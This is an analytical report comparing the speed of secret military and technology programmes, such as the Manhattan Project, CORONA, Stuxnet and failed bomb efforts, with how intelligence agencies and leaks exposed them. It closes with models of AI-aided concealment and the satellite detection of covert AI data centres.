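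| Programme | Start | Working prototype | Time | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | April 2017 | December 2017 | 8 months | – |
| U-2 | November 1954 | August 1955 | 8 months | – |
| Have Blue | 1976 | December 1977 | Under 2 years | – |
| Amber drone | 1984 | 1986 | About 2 years | – |
| CORONA | February 1958 | August 1960 | 2½ years | – |
| F-117 | Late 1978 | June 1981 | 2½ years | – |
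| Stuxnet | About November 2005 | By January 2009 | About 3 years at most | 5–10 core developers |
| American atomic bomb | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3 years 9 months | 125,000 at peak |
| British public-key encryption | January 1970 | November 1973 | 3 years 10 months | 3 |
| South African atomic bomb | 1974 | 1979 | About 5 years | 300 at most at one time |
| Soviet atomic bomb | About early 1943 | August 1949 | 6½ years | 600,000 in all |
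| B-2 | 1979 | July 1989 | 10 years | Thousands |
| A-12 Avenger II | January 1988 | None; cancelled in 1991 | 3 years | – |
| German atomic bomb | April 1939 | None by 1945 | 6 years | – |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | None; bombed in 2007 | 6 years | – |
| Chinese EUV machine | About 2019 | None by mid-2026 | 7 years | Over 3,000 |
| Libyan centrifuges | 1995 | None; given up in 2003 | 8 years | – |
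| Iraqi atomic bomb | 1982 | None by 1991 | 9 years | 27,000 |
| Iranian atomic bomb | 1985 | None; organised weapons work ended in 2003 | 18 years | – |
| Soviet engineered germ weapons | Late 1971 | None in the stockpile by 1990 | 18 years | 65,000 |

Six of the twelve successful programmes reached their goal within two and a half years, and none of the six had to create an industry first. The American, South African and Soviet bomb projects, which had to make their own explosive material, took about four to six and a half years.

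Team size is a poor predictor of speed. Three British cryptographers took almost exactly as long as the Manhattan Project because their progress depended on finding an idea rather than building a factory. Dependence on other countries is a better predictor of failure. Five of the eight unfinished programmes (the Syrian, Chinese, Libyan, Iraqi and Iranian ones) relied on foreign parts, designs or expertise.

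The times in the bottom eight rows show only how long each effort had lasted, and some might have succeeded with a few more years. War stopped the Iraqi project and an air strike stopped the Syrian one.

### The ordinary pace of weapons development

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time from the start of a major programme to a first usable capability at just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that had already reached that stage took an average of 11 years.

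That is longer than any of the successful programmes in the table, but GAO measures a different period. It usually counts from the start of full engineering development, which leaves out earlier work on the technology. It stops counting when some military units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it, often years after a prototype first worked. GAO's list also includes aircraft carriers and submarines but excludes classified programmes, so it cannot show whether secret work is faster today.

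The F-117 allows a closer comparison because its first unit became operational about 58 months after work on the aircraft began, less than half the average for ordinary programmes. But this compares one successful secret aircraft with 43 programmes of every kind, and the B-2 took ten years even to reach its first flight.

GAO also finds that starting with immature technology causes delays, which helps to explain the record of secret programmes. The Pentagon has a fast track for prototypes and quick purchases, which programmes are meant to complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it did so with immature technology, and some have ended without producing anything that troops could use. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, entered with mature technology and reached full production within five years. The U-2 and the F-117 had a similar advantage,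 since Lockheed took their engines from existing aircraft.

### Why later bomb projects took longer

A weapon may become easier to build as its technology ages. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even fairly unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to make a nuclear bomb. Two American weapons veterans wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised country with enough money and determination could build one in less than three years.

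Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* finds that nuclear weapons projects have become slower and less successful. The book compares 17 states that decided to build a bomb, using an existing dataset with a few corrections. It measures each project from that decision until the state first tested a weapon successfully, deployed untested weapons, or gave up. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since then, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Six governments gave up, and Iran's project was still unresolved.

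The drop in the success rate is the more reliable of these two results. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the 17 projects, the chance of all seven early projects succeeding would have been about 0.6 per cent. The 17-year average comes from only three countries, South Africa (5 years), Pakistan (18) and North Korea (29), and depends on disputed dates. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, dates the start of Pakistan's programme to 1972, its first bomb-grade uranium to 1983, a bomb that aircraft could deliver to 1986 and its first nuclear tests to 1998. Pakistan therefore took 11, 14 or 26 years, depending on which milestone counts. Hymans also starts the Soviet project in 1945, which makes it two and a half years shorter than in the table above.

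Hymans blames the slowdown mainly on political leaders. A bomb project needs many scientists and technicians to do difficult work carefully for years, such as keeping centrifuges spinning at high speed for months. They do this best when leaders respect their professional standards. Rulers of states with weak institutions are freer to interfere, and they often undermine the project without meaning to.

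Simpler technical explanations fit the data badly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished quickly despite starting with no experience of nuclear technology, while most of the later states had run a research reactor for years. The choice of bomb material does not explain the difference in speed either. Apart from the United States, six of the successful states used plutonium first and three used enriched uranium, including South Africa, whose project was the only fast one after 1970.

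The main rival explanation is that other countries made the work harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the year that divides the successful group from the mostly unsuccessful one, and inspections and export controls developed around it. In an interview with The Diplomat (*Jacques E. C. Hymans*, 2012), Hymans accepted that these measures had had some effect in recent years but still thought the main cause lay inside the states.

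Blanc (2008), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that the controls had more effect. The survey measures the technical capability of 52 countries rather than their leaders' intentions. Most of those that came close to being able to make a bomb took a decade or two, and very few saved much time by acquiring advanced technology from abroad. Blanc argues that safeguards lengthen the process because a government cannot easily divert imported equipment that inspectors are watching. Controls can also cause delay without blocking any shipments. Iraq, for instance, chose slow magnetic machines partly to avoid purchases that might attract attention.

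Sabotage and bombing explain less of the difference in speed between programmes. Air attacks helped to end the Iraqi and Syrian projects, two of the six that governments abandoned. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, but by then Iran had been working on centrifuge technology for more than 20 years.

Weaker industry probably slowed some of the later states, although China was poor when it started in 1955 and still tested a bomb nine years later. Urgency alone doesn't explain the difference in speed either. The United States was at war when it developed its bomb, but France took less than six years even though several of its prime ministers tried to ignore the decision to build one.

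Academic reviewers admired the book, but in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for research on international security, Matthew Fuhrmann asked for closer attention to these alternatives, and Gaurav Kampani doubted that the evidence supported the argument. Those doubts seem fair. Old technology clearly does not guarantee a quick result, but political interference and outside controls affected many of the same countries in the same decades, and 17 cases are too few to separate their effects.

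### The decision to speed up

Governments can change a programme's pace after it has begun. Koch studied when they decide to accelerate, using survival analysis of every known nuclear weapons programme. This method estimates how different conditions change the chance that a government that has not yet decided to accelerate will do so next.

A threat from a nuclear-armed rival made governments more likely to start a programme but had much less influence on whether they accelerated it. Domestic institutions had more influence on acceleration, which was more likely where nuclear agencies were more independent and less likely where civilian control over the military was weaker.

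This is consistent with the idea that scientists work better with some protection from politicians, but does not test it. A leader in a hurry might make an agency independent to speed up the work, in which case independence would be a result of urgency rather than the cause of faster progress. An order to go faster may also achieve little for years. Pakistan decided to accelerate in 1975 and again in 1977, but did not produce bomb-grade uranium until 1983.

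### How secrecy can help an idea survive

Secretive agencies have produced some radical inventions, including the spy satellite. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue that secrecy helped by letting researchers try ideas that an open organisation would have stopped at once. Most research on innovation, however, favours openness, because people who share ideas can combine and correct them.

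Secrecy inside the government is the important kind here. Hiding a project's details from a manager can give people permission to try something new, because the manager then escapes most of the blame if it goes wrong. Hiding the project from a foreign rival does not have this effect.

In Joseph and Poznansky's model, a researcher wants to run a pilot study that could cause a scandal. In an open organisation the manager has to approve the pilot, and so takes most of the blame for it, and later has to approve the finished product as well. In a secret one, the researcher can run the pilot alone and show the manager only the results. If the two people care equally about the costs, secrecy makes the difference when

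λ(B − c) < k < λ(B − xc)

where λ is the chance that the pilot will persuade the manager, B is the expected benefit if it does, k is the political cost of the pilot and c is the political cost of using the product. Whoever makes a decision bears its full cost, and the other person bears only a fraction, x.

Suppose that λ is 0.2, B is 10, c is 4, k is 1.5 and x is a quarter. The manager would expect to gain 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 from the pilot. This is less than the pilot's cost of 1.5, so the manager would refuse. The researcher would expect to gain 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8 and would go ahead, because the manager will bear most of the later cost. A manager who doesn't know about the pilot bears only a quarter of its cost, about 0.4, for the same expected gain of 1.2. The manager therefore does better by not asking questions, even if asking is free.

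The main example is MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to learn to control people's minds. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, authorised the chemist Sidney Gottlieb to run it and exempted its first $300,000 from normal financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge and kept the worst details from senior managers. One of the people they drugged, an Army employee named Frank Olson, later fell to his death. CIA investigators criticised the drugging but did not examine the rest of the programme. Dulles sent Gottlieb a critical letter, and the work continued.

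Gottlieb's team hid the details and later destroyed the files, which fits the prediction that managers will avoid learning too much. Gottlieb never explained why they did this, so the motive is an inference. The case is also poor evidence for the method, since after nearly a decade Gottlieb concluded that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to use.

The second example, CORONA, did produce something valuable. Its parent satellite programme was classified, but the Air Force ran it through normal channels and reported its details to Congress. The Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, preferred proven technology and was under pressure to save money. He forbade the team to build even a mock-up without permission. An Air Force colonel, Frederic Oder, then helped devise the plan to cancel the project publicly and restart it at the CIA.

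Sputnik's launch, four months before Eisenhower approved CORONA, complicates this case because it changed officials' minds about whether satellites were feasible and important. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case. The Air Force's earlier refusal is good evidence that an open process can block a promising idea, but nobody can tell whether secrecy would have saved this one without Sputnik.

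The theory is also narrower than its title suggests. Secrecy helps only with early tests, and the model predicts that secret bodies will reject a larger share of the ideas they try. The theory explains why some projects begin at all but does not show that they finish sooner. Joseph and Poznansky chose their cases to illustrate the theory, and two cases cannot show how often it holds.

### What secrecy costs

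A much larger body of evidence comes from American patents. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret, in fields from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses the orders and their removal to estimate the effects of secrecy.

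Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with others would mislead. But the secrecy orders had a common end date, so an invention from 1940 generally stayed secret for much longer than one from 1945. Gross used this difference to address the problem, comparing secret patents with others of the same type and year and checking how the gap between them changed over the war. Secrecy orders delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by an extra two and a half years on average, but hardly delayed those filed in 1945.

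Inventions kept secret for longer led to less later work by others. Among companies and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940, which stayed secret for longer, after adjusting for the trend in similar patents. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy itself was responsible. The difference appeared mainly in citations from inventions made three or four years later, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have deprived the field of several years of follow-up work, but not to have suppressed the ideas permanently.

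Patent secrecy also discouraged some inventors. Firms that had a large share of their patents made secret were more likely to stop patenting in those fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small firms. DuPont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues listed almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents. But the secrecy orders did keep inventions secret. New technical words from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended.

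The most relevant result for military programmes is that Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on citations to inventions by government research contractors, who could ask permission to share them with other trusted firms. Secrecy therefore seems to have held back outsiders much more than people already working on the war effort. The study measures later inventions rather than the speed of any one project, and it excludes the Manhattan Project's patents, so it cannot show whether secrecy slowed the bomb's development.

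Secrecy is more likely to slow a programme when it separates people who need each other's knowledge. India, for example, took at least 25 years to get from its first nuclear test in 1974 to a usable force. Kampani argues that the main reason was extreme secrecy, which kept the armed forces at a distance from the nuclear programme. South Asian Voices' *Article Review* calls this explanation incomplete because India was also short of money and faced sanctions on technology after the test. The objection is reasonable, but secrecy could still have made those problems worse by keeping the few available experts apart.

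The aircraft programmes also show that secrecy around a whole team does much less harm than secrecy within it. Lockheed hid the U-2 from almost everyone else but let its own engineers and mechanics work side by side, whereas the makers of the A-12 Avenger complained that they were denied lessons from earlier stealth aircraft.

### Which factors have the best evidence

Access to skilled people, parts and mature technology has the strongest evidence of any factor affecting a programme's speed. It helps explain the quickly developed American aircraft, Project Maven and the delays in Shenzhen, and GAO's review and Blanc's survey of 52 countries support it. Skill appears to matter more than equipment. Libya bought centrifuges and warhead drawings, but after eight years it had only a few test machines.

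Priority and money also affected speed. The Soviet bomb project had about 50 people in 1943, and it tested a bomb four years after Stalin expanded it. In the United States, Groves's authority to take scarce materials and staff also sped up the work. But Iraq spent billions of dollars without making a bomb, so money seems to help most when a country already has the skills to use it.

Knowing that something can be done clearly helps a programme, but the country still has to build the factories. News that a reactor could run on natural uranium probably accounts for much of the year or two that spying saved the Soviets. Yet every project that Hymans dates after 1945 began with proof that a bomb was possible, and seven of them had not produced one when his book appeared.

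The evidence on whether programmes benefit from less review is mixed. The U-2 and Have Blue benefited from having few people to satisfy, and CORONA's origins show how a cautious official can block a good idea. The A-12 Avenger shows the danger of too little review, since special access rules limited how many analysts could check the contractors' optimistic figures. A programme can probably save time by requiring fewer people to approve each step, but it needs people who can point out mistakes.

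The logical case for pursuing several technical routes at once is strong, but there is little historical evidence for it. The Manhattan Project is the only clear example of a programme that benefited, and it spent heavily on plants it could have done without. Iraq tried several methods and finished none, while South Africa built six bombs using only one method. Extra routes are useful when a programme does not know which will work and has enough people and money to pursue them all.

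Of these factors, the ability to test in secret has the least evidence of affecting speed. Cocks could check a cipher on paper, and Stuxnet's makers could experiment on real centrifuges. South Africa abandoned its test site after a Soviet satellite spotted it, but still had its first device two years later. Having to hide tests may well slow a programme down, but none of these cases shows by how much.

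## How outsiders found out, and how often they were wrong

Most of the programmes described so far became public in stages, usually through more than one channel. The table lists what first exposed each one and what later confirmed it.

| Programme | First exposed by | Later confirmed by |
|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | Human source in London, 1941 | More human sources and missing publications, 1942 |
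| Soviet atomic bomb (first test) | Air samples, 1949 | Chemical analysis of the samples, 1949 |
| U-2 | Radar, once it flew missions, 1956 | Wreck and captured pilot, 1960 |
| CORONA | Press reports on its parent programme, about 1957 | Declassification, 1995 |
| F-117 | Defence secretary's statement, 1980 | Pentagon announcement, 1988 |
| Soviet germ weapons | Accident at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Defector, 1989 |
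| South African atomic bomb | Satellite image, 1977 | President's announcement, 1993 |
| Iraqi atomic bomb | Defector and satellite images, 1991 | Inspectors, 1991 |
| Libyan centrifuges | Intelligence on the supplier, by 2000 | Seized cargo, 2003 |
| Iran's Natanz plant | Opposition group, 2002 | Inspectors, 2003 |
| Iran's weapons design | Leaked documents, 2004 | Inspectors' findings, 2015 |
| Syrian reactor | Satellite images, 2006 | Photographs from inside, 2007 |
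| British public-key encryption | American official's speech, early 1980s | GCHQ's own publication, 1997 |
| IBM's secret attack on ciphers | Independent rediscovery, 1990 | Designer's paper, 1994 |
| Stuxnet | Copies of the worm, 2010 | Officials speaking to reporters, 2012 |
| Google's part in Project Maven | Employees, 2018 | Google, 2018 |
| Chinese military AI purchases | Public tenders, 2023 and 2024 | No outside confirmation of results |
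| Chinese EUV machine | People close to the project, 2025 | Huawei executive, in part, 2026 |

In eight of these 18 cases, someone who knew the secret revealed it, either at the start or later. Human sources probably played a part in more than eight, since intelligence services protect their spies and seldom say where a tip came from. Satellite images provided the first evidence, or part of it, in three cases.

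### What each channel can show

Outsiders want to know whether a programme exists, what it is for and how far it has got. Few channels reveal all three.

| Channel | Existence | Purpose | Progress | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources | Yes | Yes | Often | Insiders exaggerate, or know only their own part |
| Satellite and aerial images | Yes | Sometimes | Construction only | Disguised or ordinary-looking buildings |
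| Air and soil samples | Yes | Usually | Only after someone has made or exploded material | No warning before then |
| Procurement trails | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Goods with innocent uses |
| Missing publications | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Large fields, where nobody notices a gap |
| Public records | Often | Often | Rarely | They leave out classified work |
| Accidents | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Plausible cover stories |
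| Use of the weapon | Yes | Usually | Yes | Too late to prevent it |

Outsiders can follow a good lead and still miss a secret programme. In *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, Alexander Bollfrass compares how American, British and West German intelligence judged the nuclear programmes of Argentina and India. Argentina began building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978, and only about a dozen people in the country knew about the whole project. A former Argentine official recalled that the nuclear attaché at the American embassy asked to inspect the site because of satellite images. The Argentines camouflaged everything and gave him a staged tour.

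Argentina itself announced the plant in November 1983. Two years later the CIA claimed to have known about it since 1981, although none of the agency's earlier assessments had mentioned the plant. Many scholars have taken the secrecy around the plant as a sign that Argentina wanted a bomb, but Bollfrass thinks the uranium was probably meant for ship or submarine reactors.

India was much more open, but its first nuclear test, in May 1974, still surprised American and British intelligence. The American post-mortem found that analysts had given "scant attention" to the few reports that hinted at India's intentions, and that each group of collectors had assumed another was responsible for getting hard evidence. Analysts had also assumed that India would keep its promises about foreign equipment and would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. British intelligence considered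 that India might use this plutonium, but cut this judgement from the version of its assessment that it shared with its allies.

Analysts can also learn from which treaties a government refuses to sign. They were right to keep watching India after it refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina refused too, but mainly out of nationalism, so its refusal made it look more dangerous than it was.

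Bollfrass's wider research, which he summarised for the political science site Good Authority, covers American, British, West German and East German estimates during the Cold War. Intelligence tended to be more accurate where international inspections were stricter, even though inspectors checked only declared sites. Agencies did worse on programmes that imported a lot, which is surprising because purchases leave a trail. British and American agencies had watched A. Q. Khan since his early days as an importer, yet they underestimated Pakistan's progress.

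They also did worse on large programmes and on those that produced nuclear energy. This seems to contradict *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Miller, 2017), which argues that a nuclear energy programme makes a country seeking a bomb more vulnerable to intelligence gathering. Both could be right, because a country with power reactors has more foreign contacts for spies to exploit but also far more legitimate activity for analysts to misread.

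### How often the estimates were right

A single forecast is hard to judge. A general who gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses may have been unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) explains that researchers therefore check many forecasts together, to see whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. In more than 60,000 judgements on national security, officials were overconfident and tended to expect things that did not happen.

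Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller counted an assessment as correct if it gave an event more than an even chance and the event happened within the stated period (ten years if none was stated), or if it gave the event less than an even chance and it did not happen. Close to 80 per cent of the testable assessments were correct. Miller left out another 54 because they used vague words such as "could" or "might".

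Accuracy rose sharply between 1957 and 1960, which the average does not show. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* puts the share of correct assessments at 39 per cent in 1957, 56 per cent in 1958, 92 per cent in 1960 and above 80 per cent in 1961 and 1963. When analysts were certain that something would happen, they were right 43 per cent of the time in 1957 and 1958 and 94 per cent of the time from 1960 to 1966. With another scholar's dates for when countries pursued weapons, the overall score falls to 75 per cent but the improvement remains. An estimate from 1974 scored 89 per cent, so the gain seems to have lasted.

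Forecasts could look accurate simply because most countries never try to build a bomb. The Brier score, calculated from Miller's data, helps check for this. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a perfect forecaster scores 0. For countries that American intelligence had marked as priority targets, analysts scored 0.52 in 1957 and 1958. They would have done better by giving every event the average probability for the period, which would have scored 0.24. From 1960 to 1966 they scored 0.065, much better than the 0.23 they would have scored with the same simple rule.

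Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. The CORONA satellites, whose first successful pictures date from 1960, do not explain it, because they concentrated on China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, while the forecasts improved mainly for American allies in Western Europe and for Japan. Nor does new leadership, because eight of the 13 members of the supervising board in 1957 were still there in 1958, and the same number remained in 1960. Miller's explanation is plausible but hard to prove, since most of the change happened between two estimates and anything else that changed in those two years could have contributed.

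Bollfrass found an even better record for British and American estimates of nuclear programmes, which were right well over 90 per cent of the time. He found that continental European agencies were wrong in about half of theirs. His figures cover technical progress as well as intentions, so they are not directly comparable with Miller's. Since the 1960s, agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. The exaggerated claims about Iraq in 2003 were a major exception.

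### Too much alarm or too little?

By contrast, the 2006 conference paper *Misunderestimation* concluded that the United States had overestimated other states' nuclear weapons programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy-related reasons. The paper examined intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons.

Much of this disagreement comes from failing to separate forecasts of which countries will seek a bomb from estimates of how far a known programme has got. If analysts study 20 countries, of which two will eventually seek a bomb, they have 18 chances to raise a false alarm and only two to miss a real programme, so their forecasts are likely to err towards alarm. In the 1950s American analysts wrongly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each.

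Progress in a covert programme is hard to judge because the government running it is trying to hide it. Analysts see what it fails to conceal and can easily miss the rest, as they missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. American agencies also expected the first Soviet bomb four years later than it came.

Fear of being wrong can push estimates up in either case. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a volume on its analysis of the Soviet Union, describes how analysts hedged towards the worst plausible threat because they believed that underestimating it could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only mean spending too much on defence. Bollfrass found some support for this in the Indian case, where analysts expected an arms race with China and Pakistan, but none in the Argentine case.

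The distinction does not fully explain the difference, because *Misunderestimation* also covers programmes that existed. Part of the remaining difference may come from mixing assessments of present capabilities with forecasts. Bollfrass found that analysts usually described accurately what India and Argentina could already do, but had much more trouble predicting what they would do next. In October 1964, for example, American analysts thought India could make about a dozen bombs by 1970. India took another two decades to build an arsenal of that size. This would count as an overestimate in a study of whether predicted bombs arrived on time, even if the same analysts had described India's reactors correctly.

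An agency's measured accuracy also depends on how its judgements are counted. It may issue ten accurate reports on a country and one badly exaggerated forecast. A researcher who scores every report will record a success rate of 91 per cent, while one who gives each country a single verdict may class the same work as an overestimate.

A claim that a country will want a bomb therefore deserves more scepticism than a claim that it already has a working reactor. An estimate that a known programme is still years from success also deserves scepticism.

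### How quickly insiders leak

Intelligence agencies are only one threat to a secret, since any insider may also tell the public. The leak model by Grimes, described earlier, has a simpler version for a programme whose size and leak rate stay constant:

P = 1 − e^(−pNt)

Here P is the chance of exposure, N is the number of people who know, t is the number of years, and p is each person's yearly chance of leaking. Grimes's lowest estimate of p is about 4 in a million.

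The Manhattan Project had a peak workforce of 125,000 and an industrial phase of about three years. For a programme with that many people over three years, pNt is 0.000004 × 125,000 × 3 = 1.5, and the chance of exposure is 78 per cent. For 1,000 people over ten years, pNt is 0.04 and the chance is 4 per cent.

Grimes's published formula gives about 70 per cent for the larger group and the same 4 per cent for the smaller one. It calculates the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and then uses that chance as the yearly rate of exposure. The rate therefore cannot exceed 1. Even if a million people knew, the formula would give at most a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year and take three years to reach 95 per cent. The simple version does not limit the rate, so it is more sensible for very large groups.

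The original paper also wrongly multiplied the current rate by the time elapsed, which works only if the number of people stays the same. For groups whose members died off, this made the chance that the secret had already come out fall over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the risk as the group grows or shrinks. If a project grew steadily from nobody to 125,000 people over three years, its average size would be half the final figure, and the estimated chance of exposure would be 53 per cent instead of 78. The correction does not affect the examples with constant numbers.

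A bigger problem is that the estimates of p come from only three exposed cases. Using the highest of the three instead of the lowest raises the chance of a leak among 1,000 people over ten years from 4 to 91 per cent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected formula but keeps the lowest earlier value of p, so it adds no new evidence about how often people leak.

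Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the three cases are too different to share a leak rate. Doctors had published the Tuskegee study in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal the NSA's surveillance. Hagen adds that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its staff can discover a particular secret. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees. If only 300 of them had known enough to expose the programme, p would be a hundred times higher, and a secret shared by 1,000 such insiders would have a 98 per cent chance of coming out within ten years. Grimes's low figure is therefore suitable only for a whole workforce, and even then the result is rough.

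The Soviet germ weapons programme is a good test of the simple formula because it had about 65,000 staff. At 4 leaks per million people per year, the formula gives an even chance of exposure in under three years. The programme lasted almost 18 years before Pasechnik defected, probably because few of the staff knew its purpose.

The model also covers only public exposure, which is a poor guide to what a rival knows. Moscow learned of the American bomb project within months, but the public did not know until Hiroshima. A spy has every reason to keep the secret from spreading further. Public leaks do not always expose a secret either. Hagen notes that people often dismiss confessions and rumours, even true ones.

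### Whether AI will help governments to hide or to find

In the historical cases, people did nearly all the concealing and searching. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model how improvements in AI might affect secret nuclear programmes. AI could help a small team to design a weapon, plan an enrichment plant and make parts that it would otherwise have to import. It could also help inspectors to search satellite images and shipping records.

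Their model gives the technology for hiding a score H, which starts at 20, and the technology for finding a score D, which starts at 50. H rises along an S-shaped curve to a maximum of 120, because even an excellent design still needs uranium and machines. D rises only in steps, by 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven. The gap between the two, G = H − D, determines the chance of detection:

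Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4G))

The finders detect 98 per cent of attempts when they lead by 10 points, 55 per cent when the scores are equal, and 12 per cent when the hiders lead by 10 points. (An earlier equation in the article has a sign reversed, but this version works.) In the model, governments begin secret weapons programmes at a rate of one every 20 years. The model then adds up the attempts that escape detection over a decade.

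The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years, depending on how quickly concealment technology doubles in the early years.

| Assumption | Doubles in 36 months | Doubles in 25 months | Doubles in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection improves slowly | 16% | 23% | 33% |
| Large, early investment in detection | Under 1% | 12% | 32% |
| Slow detection, and more states try once hiding is easy | 16% | 30% | 76% |
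| Large investment, and more states try | Under 1% | 12% | 59% |

In the slowest case, hiding overtakes detection after about six years, but investment in detection can prevent this for the whole decade. In the fastest case, hiding overtakes detection after 13 months. The investment, which raises D by 12, 10 and 10 points after one, three and six years, delays that by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then have to restrict the technology itself or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

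The highest figures depend on how governments react. If they keep starting programmes at the original rate, the chance of an undetected attempt cannot exceed 36 per cent, even if hiding becomes as easy as the model allows. The model reaches 76 per cent by assuming that up to four times as many governments will try once hiding is far ahead of detection. Allison and Herzog chose that multiplier because it seemed plausible, and no historical case directly supports it.

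The original rate is also poorly supported. It was checked against four secret efforts discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, which leaves out Libya and any programme that nobody has found. At the starting scores, the formula makes detection practically certain, which is hard to reconcile with Iraq's programme staying hidden for nine years.

In Allison and Herzog's equation, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent lowers the expected number of undetected attempts by about 6 per cent, because the maximum share of attempts that go undetected falls only from 90 to 85 per cent. Their policy claim that this change would halve the risk in the cases with the fastest AI progress therefore does not follow from their formula.

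The most important assumption is that hiding improves continuously while finding improves in small steps. Allison and Herzog defend it with historical examples. Inspectors gained new powers after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and governments began combining trade and shipping data after the exposure of Khan's network. Companies are improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, and a government can use it without waiting for an international agreement. Inspection agencies, however, may leave a promising tool unused for years while they test it and member states argue about sovereignty.

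But a government would also have to turn AI advice into working machinery. Montgomery argues that states may struggle to fit new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they often did with earlier equipment. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already so widespread that most countries will have people who can use it. AI might fill the kind of skills gap that held Libya back, but Libya would still have needed to build and run thousands of centrifuges. Allison and Herzog's model does not separately measure how much AI would speed up that work.

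## How visible a covert AI project would be

To detect a covert AI project, outsiders have to look for the chips, electricity, cooling equipment, buildings and skilled people it uses. A few particles of uranium dust can expose a secret enrichment plant, but AI work leaves no such residue, because a chip that has trained a military model looks exactly like one that has trained a shopping assistant.

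### What there is to see

Analysts usually measure compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, in H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. According to *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's public directory of data centres, Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, had about 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026. The site cost an estimated $9 billion and could supply its computers with 237 megawatts.

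Computers turn almost all of that power into heat. At full load, Omaha would give off about as much heat as a 250-megawatt plutonium reactor, a kind that the National Academies considered practically impossible to hide. A comparable centrifuge plant would draw only 300 kilowatts. But Omaha's heat would be much weaker evidence of a covert project than a reactor's, because hundreds of ordinary data centres also draw more than 10 megawatts.

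Free, frequent low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear land and finish roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, show the fans on individual cooling units. Epoch's researchers estimate a site's power from the number and size of these fans. TechSpot reports that the estimates can vary by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

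Public records fill some of the gaps in satellite pictures. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch combines the pictures with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. For example, xAI's Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but the company put turbines for it across the state border in Mississippi. Public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite pictures as an independent check on them. These methods work best in a country that publishes its permits, so the American record probably overstates what outsiders could learn elsewhere.

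### The ten-megawatt threshold

Most discussion of detection concerns giant sites like Omaha, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines smaller ones. It concludes that satellites can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody has deliberately hidden them. Detection becomes much harder below that size.

The main clue is cooling equipment that looks too big for its building. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

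| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How many places look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large plant, unusual for the size of building | Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to that of a hospital or hotel | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings |

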